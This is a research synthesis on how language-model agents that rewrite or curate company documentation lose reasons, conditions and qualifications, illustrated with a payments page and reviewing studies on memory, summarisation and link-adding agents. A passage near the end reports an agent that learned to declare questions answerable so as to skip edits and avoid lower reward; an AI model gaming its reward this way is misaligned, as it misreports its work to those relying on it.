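*How API Documentation Fails* (Uddin and Robillard, 2015) surveyed 323 software professionals at IBM. The 69 respondents to the first survey gave examples of documentation that had failed them, which the researchers sorted into ten problems. Fragmentation accounted for five examples, compared with 20 for incompleteness, 16 for ambiguity and 12 for bloat. The complaints about fragmentation were still strong. One developer had to read one page for what a function did and another for how to configure it, and a respondent to the second survey described tens of clicks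 to find one piece of information.

The other 254 people rated how often each problem occurred and how severe it was. Six problems each received a "blocker" rating from at least one person, meaning that person gave up and picked another API. All six concerned content, such as incomplete, ambiguous or incorrect information, and fragmentation was not among them. Respondents also gave five content problems higher priority than any presentation problem.

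These results suggest treating deleting and splitting explanations as different kinds of harm. Moving the bank's rule to another page fragments the documentation, which wastes people's time, while deleting the rule makes the documentation incomplete, which sometimes stops people altogether. The survey has no separate category for missing reasons, so counting a deleted rule as incompleteness is an inference. Still, a company with limited time should probably check for deletions first.

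Both studies rely on developers' reports and didn't measure how well developers did with different versions of a text. They also predate language models that can collect scattered pages and answer from all of them at once. Fragmented documentation may now be less of a problem for someone who asks an assistant, provided the retriever finds every piece, but it is no easier for someone who reads the pages directly.

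### Giving programmers explanations or withholding them

People may say they want reasons but do no better when given them. Thayer, Chasins and Ko (2020), in *A Theory of Robust API Knowledge*, tested more directly whether reasons help. They gave 54 university students programming tasks with four unfamiliar APIs, allowing 15 minutes per API. Every student had the same example code, but the researchers varied which explanatory notes appeared beside it.

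There were three kinds of notes. Notes on concepts defined terms from the subject area, such as "torus" for a ring shape. Notes on facts described what a function takes in and does. Notes on usage patterns showed how several lines of code worked together, where to change them and why they were written that way. One of the paper's examples explains that a drawing command only defines the path of a rectangle, so nothing appears on the screen until another command draws or fills it.

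Each student worked on one API without notes, one with a single kind, one with two kinds and one with all three. The table gives each kind's estimated effect on how far students got, with an asterisk where the result was statistically significant at the 5% level:

| Notes | d3.js (charts) | Natural (text analysis) | OpenLayers (maps) | ThreeJS (3D graphics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | −2.6* | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
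| Facts | −0.6 | −2.3* | −1.5* | 0.8 |
| Usage patterns | 2.1* | 2.3* | −0.7 | 0.0 |

An effect of $\beta$ multiplies the odds of getting further in the tasks by $e^{\beta}$, so the effect of 2.1 for usage patterns on d3.js means odds about eight times as high. This estimate is very imprecise, with a rough 95% range from less than two times to more than 40 times.

Notes on usage patterns helped students on two APIs and had no clear effect on the others. Students with these notes also rated their understanding of the code higher on the same two APIs. Facts without an explanation of how they fit together lowered progress on two APIs. The notes on usage patterns combined reasons with code templates, and the templates alone might account for the benefit, so the experiment can't show that people need reasons rather than isolated facts. Some notes also had little to do with the task, and reading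 them used up part of the 15 minutes. When students needed to make the ring look smooth, the facts about the relevant function helped them and the usage patterns hindered them.

Thayer and colleagues conclude that the value of an explanation depends on the task and probably on how relevant and well written the explanation is. To isolate the value of reasons, a company could give one group a page that includes the sentence on the bank's rule, give another group the same page without it, and ask both whether a limit of four is safe.

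### From a school text to a company's pages

The students in the school experiments were mostly children or undergraduates who read a text from beginning to end and then answered questions. Employees, by contrast, usually search for a page in the middle of a task, read part of it and keep it open while they work. They need to remember less, so a weak textbase should be less harmful. But they also read less of the text, so they are more likely to miss an explanation further down.

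Company documentation also differs in the knowledge needed to fill its gaps. A student who knows how the heart works can often supply a link that a text on heart disease leaves out. An expert on payments can guess that banks react to repeated failures, but has to read or be told that this particular bank reacts after five, or that this company's library silently adds an attempt. So even if gaps help knowledgeable readers, that is a weak argument for leaving local facts out of a company's documentation.

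Splitting a text across pages also gives readers more to do than removing its connections does. In the experiments on coherence, readers of the harder version still had its sentences in front of them, in order. When an agent moves two of three sentences to other pages, a reader has to suspect that something is missing and find the other pages before making the inference. The closest experiments concern hypertext, in which readers choose their own path through linked sections. In one, readers with little knowledge learned more when they chose sections that followed on from what they had just read, apparently because this gave them a more coherent reading order. For readers with moderate knowledge, choosing the most interesting section worked equally well.

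Writing each chunk so that it makes sense alone may even hide gaps in the explanation. An unexplained "it" or "as mentioned above" is annoying, but readers can tell from it that there is more to know. A sentence like "The payment service makes at most three attempts to charge a card" looks complete. If gaps help knowledgeable readers by making them stop and think, a gap they don't notice shouldn't help them.

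### Which readers of the payments page would be hurt

The table applies this evidence to three possible edits. The entries are predictions, since nobody has run the experiment on this page:

| Reader | The page loses its last sentence | The facts move to three pages | Only "Maximum attempts: 3" remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copying the number into a configuration file | No harm | No harm | Slightly faster |
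| A new engineer who wants to raise the limit | Might miss that four plus one is five | Will probably miss it without opening all three pages | Can't work it out |
| A payments expert who is new to the company | Will probably do the sum | Might suspect a bank rule and search for it | Might ask a colleague |
| An engineer who knows both rules by heart | No harm | No harm | No harm until a rule changes |

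The new engineer loses the most in every column. The last sentence of the page contains no new fact, but it is useful to this reader because it states the kind of inference that low-knowledge readers in the 1996 experiment had trouble making on their own.

The payments expert has enough general knowledge to ask a good question but not enough local knowledge to answer it. With only the fragment, this reader has to rely on colleagues, who may not know either. Ko et al. (2007) watched 17 developers at work and found that questions about the reasons for design decisions were among the hardest to answer.

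The people most likely to review the agent's edits are engineers who know both rules by heart. They could approve the shorter page in good faith because they would fill the gap from memory.

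## What repeated AI rewriting removes from a text

The payments page could lose the bank's rule even if nobody rewarded the curation agent for search rankings. Language models tend to drop or change details when they rewrite a text, and an agent that maintains documentation may rewrite the same page many times. Most of the studies below compare a text before and after rewriting or measure how well an AI agent works from the new version, and only one asked people whether anything was missing.

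### Notes that shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122

Some AI agents keep notes on what they have learned and read them before each new task. In a method called Dynamic Cheatsheet, a language model rewrites all the notes after every task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened to one set of notes on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps such as email. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no notes.

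Zhang, Hu and colleagues call this context collapse. One case is weak evidence of how often such collapses happen, but it shows that the loss can be sudden, since a company checking its agent's work at step 60 would have seen nothing wrong.

They also describe brevity bias, in which repeated optimisation tends to produce short, generic text. In earlier work on prompts for writing software tests, the optimiser kept producing near-identical instructions such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". The equivalent for the payments page would be "Set the payment limit according to the bank's requirements", which is true but doesn't help anyone choose a number.

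### Adding items instead of rewriting

The remedy, a system called ACE, never asks a model to rewrite the notes in full. It works as follows:

1. A model attempts a task and marks which existing notes helped or misled it.
2. A second call to the model examines the attempt and extracts lessons.
3. A third call turns the lessons into a few short items.
4. Ordinary code adds the items to the notes. Each item has an identifier and counts of how often it helped or did harm.
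5. The program compares the items' embeddings, after each update or when the notes get too long, and removes near-duplicates.

On AppWorld's standard test tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 53.3% without notes. ACE raised this to 70.3%, but a version without the itemised updates reached only 56.9%. The updates therefore account for 13.4 of the 17 points gained.

A curation agent that worked this way could correct the sentence about the client library and leave the bank's rule alone. The fifth step would still be risky, because "three attempts" and "three attempts, because the bank locks accounts" might have similar enough embeddings for the program to delete the longer one. A list of items can also keep every fact but lose the argument, as the three self-contained sections of the payments page did.

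Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic about ACE in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They compared ACE with giving the model raw records of past attempts. In 12 of 14 comparisons, at least one of six ways of using the records beat ACE, though having six chances to beat it favours the records.

Their clearest experiment used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes. The model received the correct solutions and updated its notes after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles when given the notes. When it wrote notes on all 19 solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

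To find out what did the damage, they restricted how GPT-5.4 could update its notes on a longer stream of puzzles:

| How the model updated its notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only added notes, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted notes but never edited them | 64.0% |
| Only added notes, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the raw records instead | 76.6% |

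Zhang, Lin and colleagues call rewriting in place the most damaging single step, but stopping it recovered only 6.8 of the 33.4 points between the first row and the last. Hiding the earlier notes as well recovered another 20. Errors in old notes apparently carry over into new ones. If that also holds for documentation, an agent might lose less by working from the original page each time than from its own last version.

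The notes also lost the conditions under which a lesson applied. In a simulated household, overgeneralised lessons misled the agent on similar but distinct tasks, such as moving an object and cleaning an object before moving it.

### Editing a document twenty times

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested AI edits to real documents from 52 fields, such as accounts, recipes and computer code, which is closer to curation than an agent's work on its own notes. Each edit came with an instruction to undo it. For example, a model might split a ledger into one file per type of expense, then merge the files back in date order. If it made no mistakes, the result would match the original, so the researchers didn't need a reference answer.

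After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, the three best of 19 models had lost or damaged about 25% of the content on average:

| Model | Match with the original after 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |

Most of the loss came from a few bad edits that each lowered the score by at least ten points, so checking a small sample of edits could easily miss them. Splitting, merging and reclassifying, which companies give to curation agents, were harder than local changes. Basic file-editing tools didn't help the models, and GPT-5.4 scored 68.3% with them.

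Laban and colleagues separated omission from distortion by counting elements, such as the steps in a recipe, before and after each round trip. Weaker models mostly deleted elements, while the best models mostly kept them but got them wrong. This method would not record a deletion if a step lost only its reason, because the step would still be counted.

These figures probably overstate the damage from today's models. In Laban and colleagues' test, a version of GPT-4o 16 months older than GPT-5.4 scored only 14.7%. The test is also harsher than ordinary curation, since an agent rarely has to reverse its own work.

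### Losing qualifications

A model can also keep a claim but drop its qualifications. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original papers or abstracts. It counted three kinds of broadening: dropping a quantity or a specific group ("parental warmth is protective"), changing a result from past to present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

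Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such a broad conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o summarised them, 65 of its summaries did, rising to 80 when the prompt asked it to avoid inaccuracies. In summaries of full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models as for human experts. Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts, so the problem isn't inherent in machine summarising. Some of the changes may be harmless, since the present tense is often a fair way to report a result.

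The same kind of broadening would turn "The bank locks an account after five failed attempts" into "Banks lock accounts after repeated failures", which sounds like a reason but omits the number an engineer needs.

Models often change how certain a sentence sounds when they paraphrase it, even though a paraphrase, unlike a summary, doesn't have to leave anything out. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model judged whether each paraphrase expressed more or less certainty than the original. This judge agreed with the average human judgement more closely than individual people did, though people often disagreed with each other. The five models changed the certainty of 37.5 to 64% of the scientific sentences, and most raised it more often than they lowered it.

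Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences from radiology reports after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first paraphrase. Whole documents changed less (15 to 25% of the claims in academic abstracts and 2 to 5% of the sentences in radiology reports), but nobody had checked that version of the measure as thoroughly.

Asking for lighter edits may not prevent such changes. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models significantly altered the meaning of human essays even when asked only for grammar edits. Making the output less random has had mixed results. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that it reduced distortion over repeated translations, and Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad conclusions in less random output, but Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty.

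### Losing track of who said it

Whether an engineer should trust a rule depends partly on where it came from. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested what happens to that information when a model condenses conversations into lasting notes. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations. The two conversations in each pair contained the same claim, but in one the user stated it, and in the other it came from a source that couldn't speak for the user, such as an outside report. Seven models each wrote notes under seven sets of instructions, mostly adapted from existing memory software.

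Across these 49 combinations, the models left out 74% of the claims that the user hadn't made, kept 8.2% with suitable caution, and overstated the authority of the remaining 17.8%. This last error occurred in every combination except one, which omitted all 350 claims, so a low error rate can mean that the model kept very little.

Specific instructions had more encouraging results than asking for accuracy in general. When the researchers told the models only to keep the claim, the error rate was 55.8%. Adding instructions to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty and whether the user had agreed reduced the rate to 9.9%, and the models kept almost as many claims.

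A missing source or date matters most when a fact goes out of date. In four constructed sessions, Kwon (2026, *Manufactured Confidence*) gave two memory products a remark that a colleague had become an administrator. The colleague later lost that status in a session that the products did not process. Both products had stored the promotion as a plain fact, and an agent relying on it wrongly granted 69% of the colleague's requests with one product and 75% with the other. In a related test, a store that kept messages word for word preserved their tentative phrasing, while both products removed it. The experiment is tiny, but the bank's threshold could go out of date in the same way.

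Ordinary software can cause such losses too. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a system that rebuilt each merged note's record from a fixed list of fields. The list left out the number of cases supporting the note, so the software silently deleted that number. The developers added an automatic check that the total support is the same before and after merging. If the model leaves out a lesson when merging, the program now copies it across unchanged.

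### Are reasons more exposed than facts?

No study here compares reasons with facts directly, and the closest evidence concerns instructions. When a coding session gets too long for a model, the software often asks the model to summarise it, then continues from the summary alone. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found 269 user instructions in 44 real sessions and had another model check which ones remained in the next summary. The summaries lacked 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

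The researchers suggest that a model summarises what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the restrictions, though perhaps not correctly. It can also recover much of what it was building from the files it has already written, but a restriction may appear only in the text being summarised. Similarly, the limit of three on the payments page is also in the configuration file, but the reason for it may be only on the page.

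Losing even a short condition can change what an agent does. In an example from *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), a user asks an agent to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary includes the task of sending the list but omits that condition, and the agent sends every title it found.

Rewriting may also remove arguments. *ARC* (2025) found that every model it tested left important arguments out of summaries of legal opinions and scientific papers. How a writer phrases a reason may also matter. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026), models looking for the reasons behind code changes missed some that the text stated as design principles instead of as problems or failures. A model may therefore recognise "A failing card would get the account locked" as a reason more easily than "Payment limits should respect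 bank policy".

Reasoning context is probably more exposed than the facts it explains, then, but the evidence for this comes mainly from conditions and restrictions.

### Why factual questions miss the loss

Suppose an agent shortened the payments page three times. These versions are invented:

| Version of the page | How many attempts? | Would a cap of four be safe? |
|---|---|---|
| The full page | Three | No |
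| "We make at most three attempts, because the bank locks an account after five failures." | Three | Apparently yes |
| "We make at most three attempts to avoid account locks." | Three | Can't tell |
| "Maximum attempts: 3" | Three | Can't tell |

All four versions would get full marks on a test that covered only the number of attempts. If the test also included "After how many failures does the bank lock an account?", the last two versions would fail that question, but the second would still pass because it has lost only the client library's extra attempt. The second version may be the most dangerous of the four because it seems to give an engineer a complete reason for thinking that four is safe, whereas an engineer who reads only "Maximum attempts: 3" might ask a colleague.

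Salle and colleagues found that benchmark scores can also fail to reflect information lost in summaries. In one benchmark, models had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. GPT-5.4's summaries left out an average of 1.76 of the three rules, yet its score hardly changed when it had to summarise more often, because the score measured whether the program worked, which didn't depend on the rules.

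### When less text is better

Some of what rewriting removes is better left out. In the experiment on updating notes, letting GPT-5.4 delete old notes raised its accuracy from 50% to 64%. Deleting a whole outdated page might likewise do less harm than repeatedly rewording a useful one.

Long text also has disadvantages for models. *Slipstream* (2026) cites losses in accuracy of 13.9 to 85% as the input gets longer, even when all the relevant information is still there. Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks need only brief instructions, or a single rule. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file that the models could consult, the models did no better than with the summary alone, and one older model did worse.

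People can also prefer the rewritten text. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026), 20 of 26 participants reported that none of the five revised software requirements they evaluated had lost information. The most common comments were about clearer wording and better readability. But a single requirement is much shorter than a page of documentation, and each participant judged only one round of revision.

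### Telling this damage apart from optimisation for search

None of these experiments rewarded a model for search rankings, so if a company's agent removes the bank's rule, the company can't assume that the retrieval score caused it. Rewriting can even make text harder to find. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) found that models revising articles sometimes replaced or omitted key terms, and question-answering systems sometimes did worse with the revised text.

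A company could separate the two causes by giving copies of the same pages to two agents that use the same model. One would try to raise the retrieval score, and the other would only have instructions to keep the pages clear and current. After the same number of rounds, the company would count how many of the original reasons, conditions and exceptions remained in each set. If the first agent had lost many more, the company should change the reward. If both had lost about the same number, changing the reward would fix little, and the company would do better to limit how often its agent rewrites a page.

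## A curation agent that adds links and leaves the text alone

An agent that only adds links between related pages can't drop the bank's rule from a page, because it never rewrites the text. Pan and Yu (2026), in *Training a Knowledge Base*, tested an agent that worked almost entirely this way. They measured how well another AI agent answered questions from the store, and no people took part.

### Learning from a question and its answer

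The agent trains on one question at a time. It first tries to answer the question from the store, using up to 15 actions. A search returns the five most similar documents, and seeing the next five takes another action. Opening a document returns its text and the full text of everything it links to. After the agent's single attempt, the program shows it the correct answer and gives it up to 30 more actions to edit the store. The edited store carries over to the next question.

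When training ends, Pan and Yu freeze the store and test it with a separate AI reader. The reader has the same search and reading tools and the same 15-action limit, but it can't edit anything and never sees the correct answers.

The main tests used KBGym, an environment Pan and Yu built around 500 fictional people. It starts with 5,864 one-sentence documents, such as "Alice Johnson's job is arborist," and no links. The people are fictional because GPT-5 mini, the model behind both the curation agent and the reader, could answer questions like those in a public Wikipedia benchmark almost perfectly without any documents.

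Questions that need a complete list take many searches in this store. One city has 29 residents, so finding them all takes at least six searches. The agent can make fewer searches necessary by writing an index document. Its text only names a topic, such as "Residents of Dorringham", and its links lead to the documents on that topic. A reader that finds a complete index can get all 29 documents by opening it.

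The agent's instructions require an index document to point to facts and never restate them. In the payments store, an index headed "Limits on payment attempts" could link to the payments page without mentioning that the limit is three. If the company changed the limit, nobody would have to correct the index.

The correct answer can help the agent tell whether an index is complete. If the agent counted nine people and the answer was 14, it knows it missed five. A reader that finds an index tends to stop searching, so a partial index can lead it to a confident wrong count.

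### The benefit depends on what training covered

The main run went through 100 training questions twice, which took just under seven hours and cost about $13. Pan and Yu then tested the store on four groups of 34 questions that overlapped with the training questions to different degrees. They use "keys" to mean the people, places, jobs, hobbies and relations mentioned in a question. "How many people in Dorringham have astronomy as a hobby?" would have two keys, the city and the hobby.

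The table shows F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1. F1 combines the share of words in the given answer that appear in the correct answer with the share of words in the correct answer that appear in the given one.

| Test questions | F1 without links | F1 after training | Change in actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training questions themselves | 0.618 | 0.912 | −25% |
| New questions, both keys in training | 0.765 | 0.941 | −12% |
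| New questions, one key in training | 0.647 | 0.706 | −2% |
| New questions, neither key in training | 0.794 | 0.765 | +2% |

F1 rose by 0.294 on the training questions and by 0.176 on new questions for which training had covered both keys. When training had covered neither key, neither F1 nor the number of actions improved. Only the 25% reduction in actions was statistically significant.

These groups are small. Every F1 score in the table equals a whole number of correct answers out of 34, so the gain of 0.176 is six more correct answers and the loss in the last row is one fewer. The experiment was also run only once, and another run might have produced different links.

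The gain on the training questions doesn't seem to come from storing their answers, because only two of the 287 documents the agent added contained an answer. Half of the gain came during the second pass, when F1 rose from 0.765 to 0.912, so a company whose agent saw each question once might get only about half the gain.

The links mainly helped with questions that the reader couldn't finish without them. On new questions of this kind with both keys covered, F1 rose from 0.12 to 0.88. When the reader could already finish comfortably, the index documents slowed it slightly on new questions because they took up places in the search results.

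Pan and Yu repeated the experiment on PhantomWiki, a fictional world whose documents and questions come from a generator that other researchers built. F1 on the training questions rose from 0.728 to 0.880, with 23% fewer actions. On questions not used in training, F1 fell from 0.765 to 0.718. The drop could be chance, but crowded search results are a plausible explanation. For example, if someone searched the payments store for refunds, an index about payment limits might push a useful page out of the top five results.

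### Far fewer links than HippoRAG, but a lower score

The agent adds links only for topics that come up in its training questions. HippoRAG 2 builds links from the documents alone, before anyone asks a question. Pan and Yu adapted it to their store by linking documents that mention the same person, place or other entity, and by adding a hub document for each entity. The results over all 136 test questions were as follows:

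| Store | Links | Original documents covered | F1 | Average actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 0 | 0% | 0.706 | 9.8 |
| Trained agent | 1,913 | 27.6% | 0.831 | 8.9 |
| HippoRAG 2 version | 196,112 | 100% | 0.919 | 7.5 |

HippoRAG's version was more accurate and needed fewer actions. It might have done better still with its usual ranking method, which Pan and Yu left out so that every store had the same reader.

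Pan and Yu emphasise efficiency instead. For each percentage point of documents covered, the trained agent gained 2.1 times as much F1. But half of the test questions had both keys in training, which favours the agent, and a company whose staff ask about a wider range of topics would see a smaller advantage. Adding fewer links also didn't mean using less computation. A simple program could find the entities in KBGym's uniform sentences with almost no computation, while the agent used 18.8 million tokens. Pan and Yu estimate that the agent would have to save tokens on about 3,400 questions to offset its training, assuming that people keep asking the questions it trained on.

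They expect coverage to grow with more training, and extrapolate that covering the whole store would take about 400 different questions. They call this a lower bound because the biggest topics tend to come up first.

### How earlier versions went wrong

The agent was less restrained in earlier versions of the experiment. In one, it made an already organised store five times as large, and the reader's score fell by 17 F1 points (0.17 on the scale above), although each edit looked constructive. Duplicates compete for the same places in the search results, so even an accurate addition can displace more useful text. Someone approving the additions one at a time would probably have missed the problem.

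In another version, 80% of the documents the agent wrote only stated an answer it had just verified. In the payments store, such a document would be a new page that reads "A limit of four attempts is not safe." It would help the next person who asked that exact question, but it would be wrong as soon as the bank raised its threshold to eight.

Pan and Yu changed the instructions in response. To control growth, they told the agent to avoid duplicates, to leave complete indexes alone and to delete an index if the store held nothing on its topic. To stop it from writing down answers, they described how an index should work ("an index points; it does not list") instead of giving only the goal. In the final run, the store grew by 4.9%, and 84% of the new documents were genuine indexes. Another 43 documents named a topic but linked to nothing.

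They credit the new wording for the shift from answers to indexes, but they don't report a comparison in which only the wording changed. An earlier version also had a broken duplicate check. The model meant to compare documents ran out of tokens before producing a reply, and the software treated the missing reply as "not a duplicate". The repaired check merged only eight documents in the final run, so it probably explains little of the agent's restraint in that run.

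The agent had tools to edit and delete text. It made three edits and 12 deletions over 200 rounds, but only its instructions kept it from making more. A company that wants to guarantee that its pages stay intact should remove those tools.

### LLM-Wiki rewrites the sources as pages of facts

LLM-Wiki also gives an AI reader links to follow, but it rewrites the documents to create them. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (Ming, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model turns source texts into wiki pages, each with a one-line summary, a list of key facts, links to related pages and references to the sources. The system keeps the original texts in an archive.

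One test question asks when the father of John V, Prince of Anhalt-Zerbst, died. The reader searches for John V, opens his page, follows a link labelled "father of John V" and finds the date on the father's page. An ordinary retriever might miss that page because the passage with the date may not mention John V.

LLM-Wiki scored higher than all seven alternatives on three public benchmarks that require combining facts. On MuSiQue, its F1 was 0.739, compared with 0.659 for the next best system. Replacing the wiki with ordinary chunks lowered F1 by 6 to 7 points across the benchmarks. Keeping the wiki but allowing only one search lowered it by 12 to 14. Much of the benefit therefore depends on a reader that follows the links.

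On AuthTrace, a benchmark about the works of five Chinese prose writers, LLM-Wiki did better than HippoRAG 2 overall but worse on questions that needed only one document (76.0% to 78.3%). Ming and colleagues attribute the lower score to LLM-Wiki's pages, which can leave out fine details. A shortened payments page would lose details in a similar way, although a reader of LLM-Wiki can still open the original.

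The system also keeps an "Error Book" of recurring mistakes, which it uses to repair pages and to warn the model about them in later batches. Its seven categories include broken links, contradictions and claims that the source doesn't support. None covers a reason or condition in the source that the page leaves out, so a page reading "Maximum attempts: 3" could pass if it had the required sections and a reference.

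Ming and colleagues call the wiki human-readable, and the sample pages are easy enough to read. But their human evaluation, in which three of them graded 240 AI answers, didn't test what people could learn from the pages.

### Rewards based on another model's answers

*WikiLoop* (Ming, Li and Que, 2026) describes a later system that trains the model that edits such a wiki. Before and after each proposed edit, a frozen AI reader answers up to three questions that the edit should help with. The reward is mainly the improvement in the reader's answers and in the evidence it finds, with a small deduction for the amount of searching required.

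The reward also includes a penalty if the reader does worse on two guard questions about unrelated pages. The penalty reduced the average harm to such questions from 0.046 to 0.016 on the reward's scale. The gain in accuracy on the target questions fell only slightly, from 12.8 to 12.1 points. Guard questions like these might catch the crowding that Pan and Yu suspect on PhantomWiki.

It would do less for the bank's rule, because the guard questions must not share a page or source with the edit. A question about the bank's threshold would never be a guard question for an edit to the payments page, though it could be one of the three target questions if someone had asked it.

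WikiLoop penalizes new pages of fewer than 200 characters as fragments, but by at most 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. This penalty doesn't apply when the agent shortens an existing page, and the penalty for the size of an edit counts only the characters added. Cutting the payments page to "Maximum attempts: 3" would therefore incur neither penalty, and could lower the score only by making answers worse.

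DeepRefine, the agent that Huang and colleagues trained on improvements in word overlap, doesn't rewrite the original text either. It edits a separate network of facts. Each link in the network is a statement, such as "Nanjing – population in 2010 – 8.005 million", so the agent can add an answer by adding a link. In one example, the question is about the 2010 population of a city popular with tourists, and the agent adds population figures for nine places.

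This resembles the answer-writing that Pan and Yu tried to stop, but the edits also helped with other questions. When Huang and colleagues tested the edited network on questions that hadn't prompted any edits, F1 with one retriever rose from 13.5 to between 18.1 and 20.1 (out of 100) on MuSiQue, but by only about two points on another benchmark.

DeepRefine's reward covers only the question that prompted the edit, so an edit that worsens answers to other questions doesn't reduce it. Early in training, the agent learned to declare more questions answerable, which let it skip editing and avoid a lower reward. Huang and colleagues call this a kind of reward hacking and report that the agent later reasoned at greater length and made better edits.

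Pan and Yu argue that better access to existing facts generalises to new questions and that added content doesn't. The results of DeepRefine and *WRITEBACK-RAG* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) count against this. WRITEBACK-RAG merges passages that helped answer training questions into new passages of about 80 tokens and leaves the originals untouched. It improved results on new questions in all 48 combinations of model, method and dataset, by 2.14 points on average.

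But added text can be wrong or become outdated, a risk that an index document mostly avoids. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may invent details in the new passages, and their system can't delete passages or resolve contradictions. If the bank changed its threshold, a merged passage would keep the old number until someone noticed.

### A test on real pages

KBGym's sentences all follow templates, so its results may not carry over to ordinary documentation. *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (Cochran, 2026) used a real 709-page wiki maintained by a language model. The experiment kept the text identical and changed only how an AI reader could find the pages, mainly through a one-line summary in each page's metadata and a search tool that displayed those summaries.

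Claude Opus 4.8 answered 40 questions under several conditions, and GPT-5 graded the answers. Average quality was 6.32 out of 8 with the agent's changes and 6.30 without them. The cost per answer fell by 34% when the model could search freely. Better access can therefore make it cheaper to answer questions from real prose without rewriting it.

Correctness and completeness together fell slightly, by 0.18 points out of 4. Overall scores fell most on questions that required gathering information from many pages, although a complete index should be most useful for these. But Cochran's own grades agreed only weakly with GPT-5's, so small differences in quality are uncertain.

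The wiki already had a large index of its pages, but in a pilot Claude never opened it and instead went straight to where it thought a page probably was. Pan and Yu also expect index documents to help a stronger reader less, since it can find more by searching. Their result with GPT-5 mini may therefore overstate the benefit for the best current models.

### Would the links help people?

An index document is a heading with a list of links, like a page in a table of contents, so the format is familiar to people too. If an agent had split the payments page into three, an index headed "Limits on payment attempts" could help the new engineer find the other two pages.

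But the index couldn't include the statement that four plus one is five, since it may only point to facts. Links can bring scattered facts together, but the argument that connects them has to be in the text. This is a good reason to leave the payments page whole.

An index is also less convenient for a person than for KBGym's reader, which gets the full text of every linked document in one action. A person might have to open 29 pages, much like the developers who complained about tens of clicks. Showing a preview under each link would reduce the difference. The trained agent's store scores lower than the HippoRAG version but might be easier to browse, because it has about one link for every three original documents rather than about 33 links per document.

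The case that added links help people is probably strongest for questions about lists, because the AI reader gained most on those. On the second pass through the training questions, F1 on simple counting questions rose from 0.33 to 1.00, while F1 on simple chains of facts was already 1.00. A similar question in documentation would be "Which services use this client library?", which an engineer should ask before changing the library. KBGym has no questions that ask for a reason.

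The agent's indexes were weaker for relations of this kind. Its city indexes included 95% of the documents that belonged in them, but its indexes of direct relations, such as someone's friends, included only 73%, and 22% of their links were wrong. If an index of services that use the library left out a quarter of them, an engineer might trust the list and break the missing services. Searching without an index might be safer, because the engineer would have less reason to think the results were complete.

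A company could test this by giving two groups of engineers the same pages, but giving only one group the index documents. It could then ask both groups to find everything that a change to the bank's threshold would affect, and count what each missed. If the indexes did more harm than good, the company could delete them and still have every original page.

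## Keeping separate text for machines

An agent that only adds links leaves the source text alone, but people still come across its index documents when they search the store. A company could instead keep text written for software only in the search index or in files for AI agents. People would then read the payments page as its author wrote it, and rewrites that suit one retriever, like DocOpt's, would do less harm. Google discourages separate versions for its own search engine, but a company that runs its own index can decide for itself.

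### Predicted questions in the index

The least intrusive machine-side text is a set of questions. Doc2query trains a language model on search questions and the passages that answer them. The model then reads each document and predicts questions people might ask about it, and the software appends them to the indexed copy. The payments page says "attempts to charge a card", so BM25 might rank it low when someone asks how often the company "tries a payment". A predicted question with those words would fix the mismatch, and people reading the page wouldn't see the question.

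*Doc2Query++* (Kuo, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that predicted questions tend to repeat a document's main topic and miss the others. In one example, a piece of financial advice covers student loans and which shares to sell, but all three doc2query questions are about the loan. The payments page might similarly get thirty versions of "How many attempts do we make?" and none about the bank. Appending questions can also harm a dense retriever, because the extra text changes the document's single embedding.

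Doc2Query++ tries to solve both problems:

1. A program groups similar sentences from the whole collection into topics and notes which topics each document covers.
2. A language model picks ten keywords for the document, some from its text and some from its topics.
3. The model writes 30 questions, three at a time, with instructions to cover every topic.
4. The software stores the questions' embeddings in a second index, each with a link to its document, and leaves the embedding of the original text unchanged.

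When someone searches, the system combines the scores from the two indexes:

$$S(d) = (1-\alpha)\,\text{sim}(q, d) + \alpha \max_{j}\,\text{sim}(q, u_j)$$

Here $q$ is the person's question, $d$ is the document and $u_j$ are its predicted questions. A predicted question counts only if it is among the 1,000 in the whole collection closest to $q$, and a document with none of these gets zero for the second part. Kuo and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which gives the two parts equal weight.

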